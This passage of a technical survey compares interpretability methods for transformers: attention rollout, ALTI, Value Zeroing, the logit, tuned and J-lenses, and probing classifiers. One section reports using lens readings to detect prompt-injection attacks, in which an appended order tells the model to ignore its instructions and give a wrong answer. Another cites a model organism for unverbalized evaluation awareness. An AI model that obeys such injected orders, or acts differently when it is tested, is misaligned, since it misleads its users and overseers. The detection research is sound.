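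In layer 1, rollout has only added the identity matrix to raw attention, which raises the classification token's score for itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. Moving that one token up the ranking reduced the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32. On short sentences, these correlations depend heavily on how a method treats special tokens.

The advantage was much smaller on a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients on 100 examples, using DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across examples. They also looked at how BERT resolved a pronoun in two sentences. Rollout matched the model's prediction in one sentence, and flow matched it in both.

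### When the reference scores are uncertain

A correlation of 0.71 with blank-out is strong evidence only if blank-out is correct, and it may not be, because replacing a word creates an odd sentence that the model may handle oddly. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that different gradient methods often disagree, so if rollout agrees poorly with gradients, either could be wrong. Two methods could also agree well overall because both rank punctuation low, yet disagree about the word that decides the answer.

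The 2023 paper therefore recommends tasks where researchers know in advance which word should matter. Verb agreement is such a task, and one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples shows a problem that a rank correlation can miss. In a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", the model correctly predicted a singular verb, and making "article" plural reversed its prediction. Rollout and flow gave relatively high scores to both nouns, so the scores didn't clearly separate the subject, "article", from the distractor, "systems".

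### Measuring contributions instead of weights

Later methods still multiply across layers but replace the attention weights with estimates of how much each token contributes to a layer's output. The best-known are ALTI and Value Zeroing.

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) is the method of Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà. It starts from the fact that the output of an attention block at position *i* is a sum of vectors, one from each position *j*, plus a constant. Each vector T_i(x_j) already includes the attention weights, the value and output matrices and the normalisation, and the vector from position *i* itself also includes the residual stream. ALTI scores position *j* by how close its vector is to the output y_i:

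$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method rescales the scores in each row to sum to 1 and multiplies the matrices as in rollout. It needs no identity matrix because the residual stream is already included.

Suppose three positions contribute 5, −2 and 1 to a one-dimensional output, which is therefore 4. Their distances from the output are 1, 6 and 3, so ALTI scores them 3, 0 and 1, or 0.75, 0 and 0.25 after rescaling. Scoring by size alone would give 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. ALTI takes direction into account, but it gives the second position a score of zero even though removing that position would raise the output from 4 to 6.

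Ferrando and colleagues tested the method by removing the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop means the removed tokens had more effect on the prediction. They compared the method with five gradient-based methods and GlobEnc, which also multiplies matrices across layers but scores each contribution by the length of its vector.

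| Model and task | Rollout | GlobEnc | Best gradient method | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film-review sentences | 0.074 | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 0.076 | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| BERT, full film reviews | 0.090 | 0.207 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| BERT, verb agreement | 0.108 | 0.251 | 0.317 | 0.372 |
| RoBERTa, film-review sentences | 0.076 | 0.161 | 0.231 | 0.269 |
| DistilBERT, film-review sentences | 0.152 | 0.240 | 0.295 | 0.332 |

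Rollout came last in every row, with ALTI scoring at least twice as high throughout and more than four times as high for BERT on film-review sentences. GlobEnc and ALTI also multiply their matrices across layers, so most of rollout's weakness here seems to come from using attention weights to measure contribution. ALTI also did well on the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. For BERT on film-review sentences, the probability fell by an average of 0.044 with the tokens ALTI chose and 0.270 with those rollout chose.

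*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces **Value Zeroing**, which measures how much position *i* depends on position *j* within each layer. It sets the value vector of *j* to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's output at *i*. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention pattern doesn't change. The score is the cosine distance between the new hidden state and the original one, and the scores for different layers can then be multiplied. Unlike ALTI, Value Zeroing includes the feed-forward block, but it has to recompute the layer for each zeroed token.

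The 2023 study used sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines the form of the verb, which was masked. The study used half of its 4,276 examples as the test set. Raw attention did worse than random scores at picking out the deciding word in BERT, while Value Zeroing gave that word more weight than the other layer-by-layer methods did. The study then multiplied each method's scores across layers and calculated the rank correlation between the results and blank-out.

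| Scores multiplied across layers | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights (rollout) | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention weights times vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Rollout's correlation with blank-out was 0.71 in the original paper and is slightly negative here, although both studies tested grammatical agreement. The main difference is probably the model. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small network for this task alone, whereas BERT has twelve layers and much of its attention goes to special tokens. In an example from the fine-tuned model, the attention-based methods mostly highlighted the classification token, which the task didn't use. The original paper's DistilBERT result had already suggested that the high correlation might not carry over to pretrained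 models.

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation in the table, but 0.31 is still low. The comparison may also favor it, because Value Zeroing and blank-out both remove information. How much the other repairs improve on rollout depends on the test. GlobEnc clearly beat rollout in Ferrando and colleagues' deletion experiments, but here its correlation with blank-out is no better than that of random scores.

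### Benchmarks on vision transformers

Many recent comparisons that include rollout use image classifiers. Vision transformers usually also have a classification token, and rollout traces that token's attention back to the image patches. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on the same 1,000 images, using seven vision transformers and one convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. They could apply rollout only to ViT-B/16, because the other transformers have no classification token that attends to the whole image.

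| Method on ViT-B/16 | Peak inside the object's box (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | −0.120 |
| AttnLRP (passes the class score back through the layers) | 0.83 | 0.926 | −0.025 |
| Grad-CAM (combines late features with gradients) | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 2.692 | −0.050 |
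| RISE (hides random parts of the image) | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.089 |

The first score is how often the highest point of a map falls inside a rectangle around the object. The objects are large and usually central, so a random point falls inside 61% of the time, and rollout's 64% is barely better. Rollout was the most stable method on this model, but its maps were almost flat, and a completely flat map would be perfectly stable while being useless.

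The faithfulness estimate measures how well a map's scores match the changes in output when parts of the image are hidden. Rollout had the lowest value of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. This is weak evidence, because the differences between methods on this measure were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Nishankar and colleagues left rollout out of those tests because they ran it on only one model. A second faithfulness measure showed no clear difference between any of the methods. The benchmark also used a single random seed, and its stricter localisation test, which uses the exact outline of the object, did not include rollout.

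Rollout looks better in Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, a reproduction study. They used each method's map to separate the object from the background after an adversarial attack, a small change to the image designed to mislead the model. On a standard vision transformer, rollout classified 72% of pixels correctly, compared with 64% for raw attention, 67% for Grad-CAM and 73% for Transformer Attribution, a method that combines attention with gradients. In the original study, rollout scored below Grad-CAM, at 67% against 69%, so their order didn't reproduce.

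The two benchmarks are compatible because they measure different things. A diffuse map can cover most of an object while its highest point lies elsewhere. Rollout can't distinguish between classes, but it doesn't need to in order to separate one object from its background. A map that matches the object isn't necessarily faithful, because the model may well have used the background.

The repaired methods also have problems on images. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that ALTI's scores were almost all zero on one vision transformer, where it did worse than random scores. ALTI was competitive on a second model, but GlobEnc had similar trouble there. The paper attributes the zeros to multiplying small numbers in layer after layer, and in ALTI also to the step that sets some contributions to zero. It instead computes scores from several starting layers, leaving out the first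 half of the network, and adds them up. Multiplying across layers can therefore cause problems even when the layer scores are better than attention weights.

### Decoder-only language models

The language models in these experiments were encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Most current language models are decoder-only and use a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would then favour early tokens. This bias appears even when attention is uniform, because the first token can attend only to itself and any weight that reaches it stays there. For example, if three tokens always divide their attention equally among the tokens the mask lets them attend to, the last token's rollout after 12 layers is (0.944, 0.048, 0.008).

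Attention sinks make this worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token receives 84% of attention on average. If every later token gave it that share in each of 16 layers, rollout would assign the first token 99.98% of the total. Abnar and Zuidema suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to, which would address the effect of the mask but not the sink.

Metzger and colleagues extended attention flow, though not rollout, to decoder-only models. They rescaled the flows so that tokens would score equally if all attention weights were equal. In GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, the first token still contributed most regardless of the input. They suggested that DialoGPT's result might reflect the many very short comments on Reddit, but attention sinks would explain the result in both models.

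The rest of the scores did change sensibly in one example. When GPT-2 completed "My name is John, my profession is" with "doctor", the flow shifted strongly towards "profession". Metzger and colleagues gave examples like this but did not compare the flows with the effects of removing tokens. The correlations and deletion scores for BERT and its relatives can't replace that comparison, because those models have neither the causal mask nor the same concentration of attention on the first token.

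## The logit lens as a reading of intermediate predictions

Attention rollout gives the same token scores for every possible prediction. The logit lens starts from hidden states and turns them into words. A model normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding only after the last layer. The logit lens applies them to the hidden state h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

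The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the distributions from successive layers converge fairly steadily on the model's final answer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call this sequence of distributions a prediction trajectory and view each layer as making a small correction to a provisional guess about the next token.

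The final hidden state is h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. This makes sense only if intermediate layers already use the output layer's coordinates. For example, the direction that raises the logit of "Paris" after the last layer would have to stand for "Paris" at layer ℓ too. The shared residual stream makes this plausible, but training doesn't enforce it, because the loss depends only on the final output.

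The logit lens can give the wrong word with high confidence even when the intermediate state determines the model's answer. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, A and B, whose logits are the first and second coordinates of the final hidden state. If the hidden state at an intermediate layer is (0, 2), the logit lens gives B a probability of 0.88. (Normalising gives (−1, 1), but the gap is still 2, so the probability is the same.) If the later layers then swap the two coordinates by adding (2, −2), the final state is (2, 0) and the model predicts A with probability 0.88.

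### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues report that it gives poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. On GPT-Neo-2.7B they saw no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token.

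Some models' design makes that last error likely. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports it in Mamba, a recurrent language model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In the earliest layers, a hidden state is still close to its token's embedding, so decoding it with that matrix returns the input token.

The lens can also be biased towards particular words. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which is 0 when they match. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one with 75 times as many parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias of several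 bits makes it hard to interpret the lens's predictions across layers as a belief that changes with new evidence, because anyone who knows the bias can predict much of the change in advance.

Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes for the logit lens's errors. The first is that the lens leaves out the additions from later layers. If these are far from zero on average, leaving them out removes a constant that the model relies on. The second is that the coordinates of the hidden states drift from layer to layer. The covariance matrices of hidden states, which describe how the coordinates vary together, were less similar for layers further apart. A few coordinates with very high variance, which appear at some layers and not at others, make the problem worse.

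### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both by adding a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the two-word example, a matrix that swaps the coordinates, with a constant of zero, would give the right answer. Belrose and colleagues froze the model, started each matrix at the identity, and trained the matrix and its constant to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution. Training all the matrices and constants took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

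On held-out text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was much smaller. It also worked on BLOOM. Paulo and colleagues found the same advantage in perplexity on two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

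A lens with low perplexity predicts the model's output well, but it may rely on features the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues therefore searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output. They removed a direction by replacing its value with the average over many texts, and measured how much the lens's output changed. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

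In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. They replaced the ten most important directions in Pythia 160M with values from an unrelated text. The changes in the two outputs were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### What a trained lens can add

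A common objection to the tuned lens is that its predictions may reflect information learned in training that the layer itself doesn't contain. Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the lens to match the model's own output rather than correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts the model doesn't know. This is a good answer to the concern about outside facts, but the lens could still learn to perform computations that the model performs only in later layers.

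In an extreme case, the later layers of the two-word model might not depend on h_ℓ and always end at (2, 0). A tuned lens with a matrix of zeros and a constant of (2, 0) would then match the model perfectly at a layer that has no effect on the answer. In a more realistic case, a middle layer represents "France" and later layers retrieve the capital. The lens can learn to map "France" to "Paris" and output "Paris" before the model has retrieved it.

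Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found evidence that something like this happens when they compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. When they removed the lens's constant, a vector that is the same for every input, its readings became nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions in those layers therefore came almost entirely from the constant. The causal tests of 2023 could not have detected this, because removing a direction from the hidden state doesn't change the constant.

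In later layers, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer without the intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying the planet Mars to reach the answer "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until the upper layers, where it showed "Mars" and then "red".

The choice between the logit lens and a tuned lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though this was an exploratory check with a single random seed.

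### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry is the change in one coordinate of the final hidden state per small change in one coordinate of h_ℓ. The J-lens averages this matrix over many texts and positions and puts it where the tuned lens has its trained map:

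$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average runs over a thousand texts, every position *t* in each, and every position *t′* from *t* onwards. If J_ℓ is the identity, the J-lens is the logit lens. In the two-word example, J_ℓ swaps the coordinates, so the J-lens gives A.

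The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one text. In a question about capitals, pushing the hidden state towards "France" makes the model more likely to say "Paris", while in an article about wine the same push would favour other words. Over a thousand unrelated texts, most of these effects should cancel, leaving a general tendency to say "France" at some point. The J-lens is therefore supposed to show which concepts the model is disposed to put into words, now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against reading its output as a prediction of the next token.

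To test this, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate word, such as "Mars", that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how high each lens ranked that word. The J-lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

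The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens direction. This comparison favours the J-lens somewhat, since its directions are computed from derivatives of the output. In a stricter experiment, they told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part that a few J-lens directions could reconstruct, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one concept for another in each part, using changes of equal size. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-lens part and in 5% with the remainder.

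The logit lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragments "black" and "ext". Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and Barez and colleagues also note that it works best in a certain range of layers.

### What averaging the Jacobian leaves out

Because J_ℓ is an average over texts, it can hide what happens in each one. Suppose the later layers of the two-word model swap the coordinates in half of all texts and leave them unchanged in the other half. Every entry of J_ℓ is then 0.5, so it maps (0, 2) to (1, 1). The J-lens gives A and B equal scores, although in every text the model gives one of them a high probability.

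Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe the effect in general. For a direction *v* of length 1 in the hidden state, the size of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, *a*, is the average size of the change in the final hidden states when the model's state moves along *v*. The other two, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high when the change is similar at all later positions, and ρ_c is high when it is similar across texts. In the example, moving along the direction that separates A from B has opposite effects in the two kinds of text, so ρ_c is 0 and the lens can't detect the difference. A document's topic would be easy to detect because its influence changes little over many tokens, while a word's part of speech would be harder. A feature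 that the model uses differently each time may therefore be missing from the J-lens, even if it is important.

Two other papers try to reduce the loss. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most positions contribute only noise, and gets significantly better readings by averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions where the Jacobian is largest. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results.

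### The reported failure on GPT-2

One attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium failed. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on the small model and at 22 of 23 on the medium one, often by a wide margin. In early layers of the small model, the J-lens's median rank for the token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was 43 or better.

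This comparison measures how well a lens predicts the next token, which the J-lens isn't designed to do. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on their own model and also found the J-lens worst at matching the next-token distribution, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", since a lens that shows the next word can't also show "Mars".

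The GPT-2 test also measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to testing the claim. The J-lens did worse on this measure too, and this result is harder to dismiss because the lens averages over effects on later positions. But the actual token three places ahead is often a comma or "the", and a lens that reads the model's concepts well wouldn't necessarily give it high probability. Neither measure tested whether a lens could find an intermediate word that the model never outputs.

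Model size could explain the result, since Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have the same structure. The logit lens also does unusually well on GPT-2. The small amount of data probably isn't the explanation, because fitting the J-lens on 30 texts and then on 150 gave much the same result on GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues had found an advantage on their own tests with as few as ten. The GPT-2 test is a good reason not to use the J-lens to predict upcoming words on small models, but it doesn't show whether the J-lens can recover intermediate concepts there.

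A closer test on a mid-sized model gives only weak support for the J-lens over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed words in Minerva-7B, which are words that a lens can find in the hidden states but the model doesn't output. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the layers, the J-lens found one on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. On all four prompts where the lenses disagreed, only the J-lens found a suppressed word, but that would happen by chance one time in sixteen. In the early layers, the J-lens did better on six prompts and the logit lens on four, a difference the paper treats as noise.

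### Vision transformers that decode backwards

Researchers have also applied the logit lens to images. They take the hidden state of each image patch, treat it as if it were the classification token after the last layer, and read off the score for a class such as "elephant". They expect patches on the elephant to score higher than patches in the background.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, checked this on dozens of pretrained models. They used images with known object outlines and calculated the share of images in which the average score was higher on the object than on the background.

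| Model | Images where the object scores higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |
| SigLIP-B/32 (matches images with captions) | 22.5% |
| CLIP-B/16 (matches images with captions) | 2.0% |

Most of the ordinary classifiers behaved as expected, but a few usually gave the background the higher score and were still accurate. Every model that matches images with captions also usually scored the background higher, though SigLIP-B/32 did so less consistently than the others. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small models on synthetic images, the same data could produce either pattern depending on the random seed.

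They also prove, for a classifier with one attention layer, that the same optimal output is compatible with both patterns. In a simplified version, an object patch holds 3 units of evidence for the right class and two background patches hold 1 unit each. Attention multiplies the total by a number α and writes it to the classification token, and the output layer divides by α. The model's output is therefore 5 for any nonzero α, and the training loss is the same. Apart from an amount that attention adds equally to every patch, decoding the patches with the same output layer gives 3/α, 1/α and 1/α. The object scores highest when α = 1 and lowest when α = −1, and the patches are almost indistinguishable when α = 100.

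The percentages don't apply to language models, because an image classifier's output layer is usually trained on the classification token alone, whereas a language model's unembedding is trained at every position. The proof's reasoning still applies to intermediate layers, since later layers can undo a change of sign just as they can undo the swap in the two-word example. Researchers therefore have to check whether the logit lens works on each model.

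### Predicting behaviour from lens readings

Belrose and colleagues used lens trajectories to detect prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in the input gives the model new instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, with and without an added order to ignore the other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log probability of every option at each layer, then tested whether an outlier detector trained only on normal prompts could recognise the attacks.

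The baseline, which needs no lens, fits a normal distribution to the hidden states of one middle layer and measures how far a new hidden state lies from that distribution. The table gives AUROCs for one of the paper's two outlier detectors.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state distance | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
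| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens beats the logit lens, with an average of 0.87 against 0.70, but the hidden-state distance averages 0.89, and the tuned lens beats it only on ARC-Challenge. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the tuned lens with the distance would help, since the tuned lens method follows a few numbers through every layer and the distance uses a whole hidden state from one layer, but they didn't test this. Every attack used nearly the same sentence, so the experiment shows that a detector can spot a strange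 input, which is easier than spotting a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

A lens can also measure how hard a question is for a model. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with when in training the model settled on its answer. Questions that the model learned late in training tended to need more layers, with rank correlations across 11 tasks ranging from 0.16 to 0.66 for the tuned lens and from −0.34 to 0.62 for the logit lens.

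Intermediate predictions are sometimes more accurate than the model's output. When the worked examples in a prompt contained wrong answers, tuned-lens predictions from BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models were most accurate at an early layer and had fallen to chance by the last. A disagreement between an early layer and the output might therefore be a sign that the output is wrong, but a researcher would have to choose the layer using separate data.

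The J-lens has had mixed results as a predictor. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a reading taken just before the response began to predict whether a specially trained model would write a certain marker in it. With a readout from Anthropic's work, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance. An extended word list raised it to 0.717, so much of the performance depends on which words the researcher looks for. With that list, results ranged from 0.821 on ordinary chat prompts to 0.516 on the hardest benchmark.

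Entropy-Lens avoids that choice. It reduces the logit lens's distribution at each layer to its Shannon entropy, and the resulting sequence of numbers can be the input to a classifier meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. The entropy doesn't record which word is most probable. In the two-word example it is 0.37 nats both at the intermediate layer, where the lens ranks B first, and at the end, where the model ranks A first, so the sequence doesn't show the reversal. The entropy of the final distribution requires no lens and was one of Ostmeier and colleagues' baselines. The entropies of the earlier layers are worth computing only if they improve on that baseline for the same answers.

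## Probing classifiers as a test of what hidden states encode

The logit lens can't show many properties that interest researchers, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true, because these properties don't correspond to any one vocabulary item. To study them, researchers can train a probing classifier, or probe, which is a small classifier that predicts such a property from hidden states. The tuned lens is a probe trained to predict the model's own output.

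Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the standard procedure. The researcher freezes the model, runs it on labelled texts, and saves the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer for each labelled word or text. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs and measures its accuracy on the rest. The simplest common choice is a linear probe,

$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b)$$

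where the matrix A has one row per label and training sets A and *b*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more nonlinear layers in between, so it can learn more complicated rules.

The held-out data are essential because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred hidden states perfectly, including a random one, when each state has around 4,000 coordinates, as is typical in a model with seven or eight billion parameters. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate how many examples a researcher needs to tell which of two probing set-ups is better. They run a small pilot, then choose a training set large enough that a theoretical bound on the probe's error is half the difference seen in the pilot. With 4,096 coordinates, a bound of 5 percentage points requires about 40,000 examples.

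However, the derivation counts the possible settings of D + 1 weights with 2³² values each as 2³² × (D + 1), when the correct number is 2³² raised to the power D + 1. With the correct count, the bound at 40,000 examples exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The simulations support the recommended sizes better, because the simulated chance of detecting the difference at those sizes was always at least 80%.

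### Three readings of a high score

A high probe score on held-out data could mean that the property is present in the hidden states, that it is easy to extract, or that the model uses it. Belinkov notes that papers often use the terms "quality", "readability" or "usability" without defining them.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that hidden states contain information about a property, such as a word's part of speech. The model computes these states from the text, so they can't contain any information about the property that isn't already in the text. If they preserve the text completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any property of the text from them, and we then learn little about the model from the probe's score. How easily a probe can extract the property is more informative, but this depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data.

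A probe's success in recovering a property doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover it from the trained models.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe could therefore score well by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag, even if the hidden states didn't represent parts of speech at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. For their control task, they gave each word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task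 only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT, with 45 part-of-speech tags and about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
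| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, made no useful difference. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units helped and barely reduced accuracy.

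On a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each vocabulary item had one fixed target: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. The simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, so the MLP's extra 3.3 points on the real task are hard to attribute to anything in ELMo.

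When selectivity is low, high accuracy alone can't rule out that the probe memorised the real tags. Low selectivity doesn't prove that it did, because a flexible probe may be able to memorise tags and still rely on a genuine regularity when there is one.

### What control accuracy depends on

The method assumes that hidden states can't encode random tags, so any success on the control task comes only from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They also tested an alternative without a separate classifier, which puts a trained sequence of vectors before the text and has GPT-2 output the label.

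| Method | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, random tags (%) | Random weights, real tags (%) | Random weights, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell sharply from one model to the other for every method, so it doesn't depend only on the probe. A probe has to identify a word from its hidden state before it can predict the word's tag, and some hidden states make this easier than others.

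Which method is best also depends on the baseline. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, but on the random one it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it learns little by itself. A prefix that has to work through a random network may instead be harder to train than a classifier on top of one, and they leave the question open. The two probes also aren't perfectly matched, since the MLP received a mixture of all layers and the linear probe received only the last.

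Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers shows the same dependence. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0) because control accuracy was about six points lower there. They suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer. Selectivity is therefore better suited to choosing between probes on the same hidden states than to ranking layers or models. Belinkov points out that it is also hard to apply to properties of whole sentences. Sentences rarely repeat, so a probe has no fixed arbitrary labels to memorise.

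### Scoring description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning to predict the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits.

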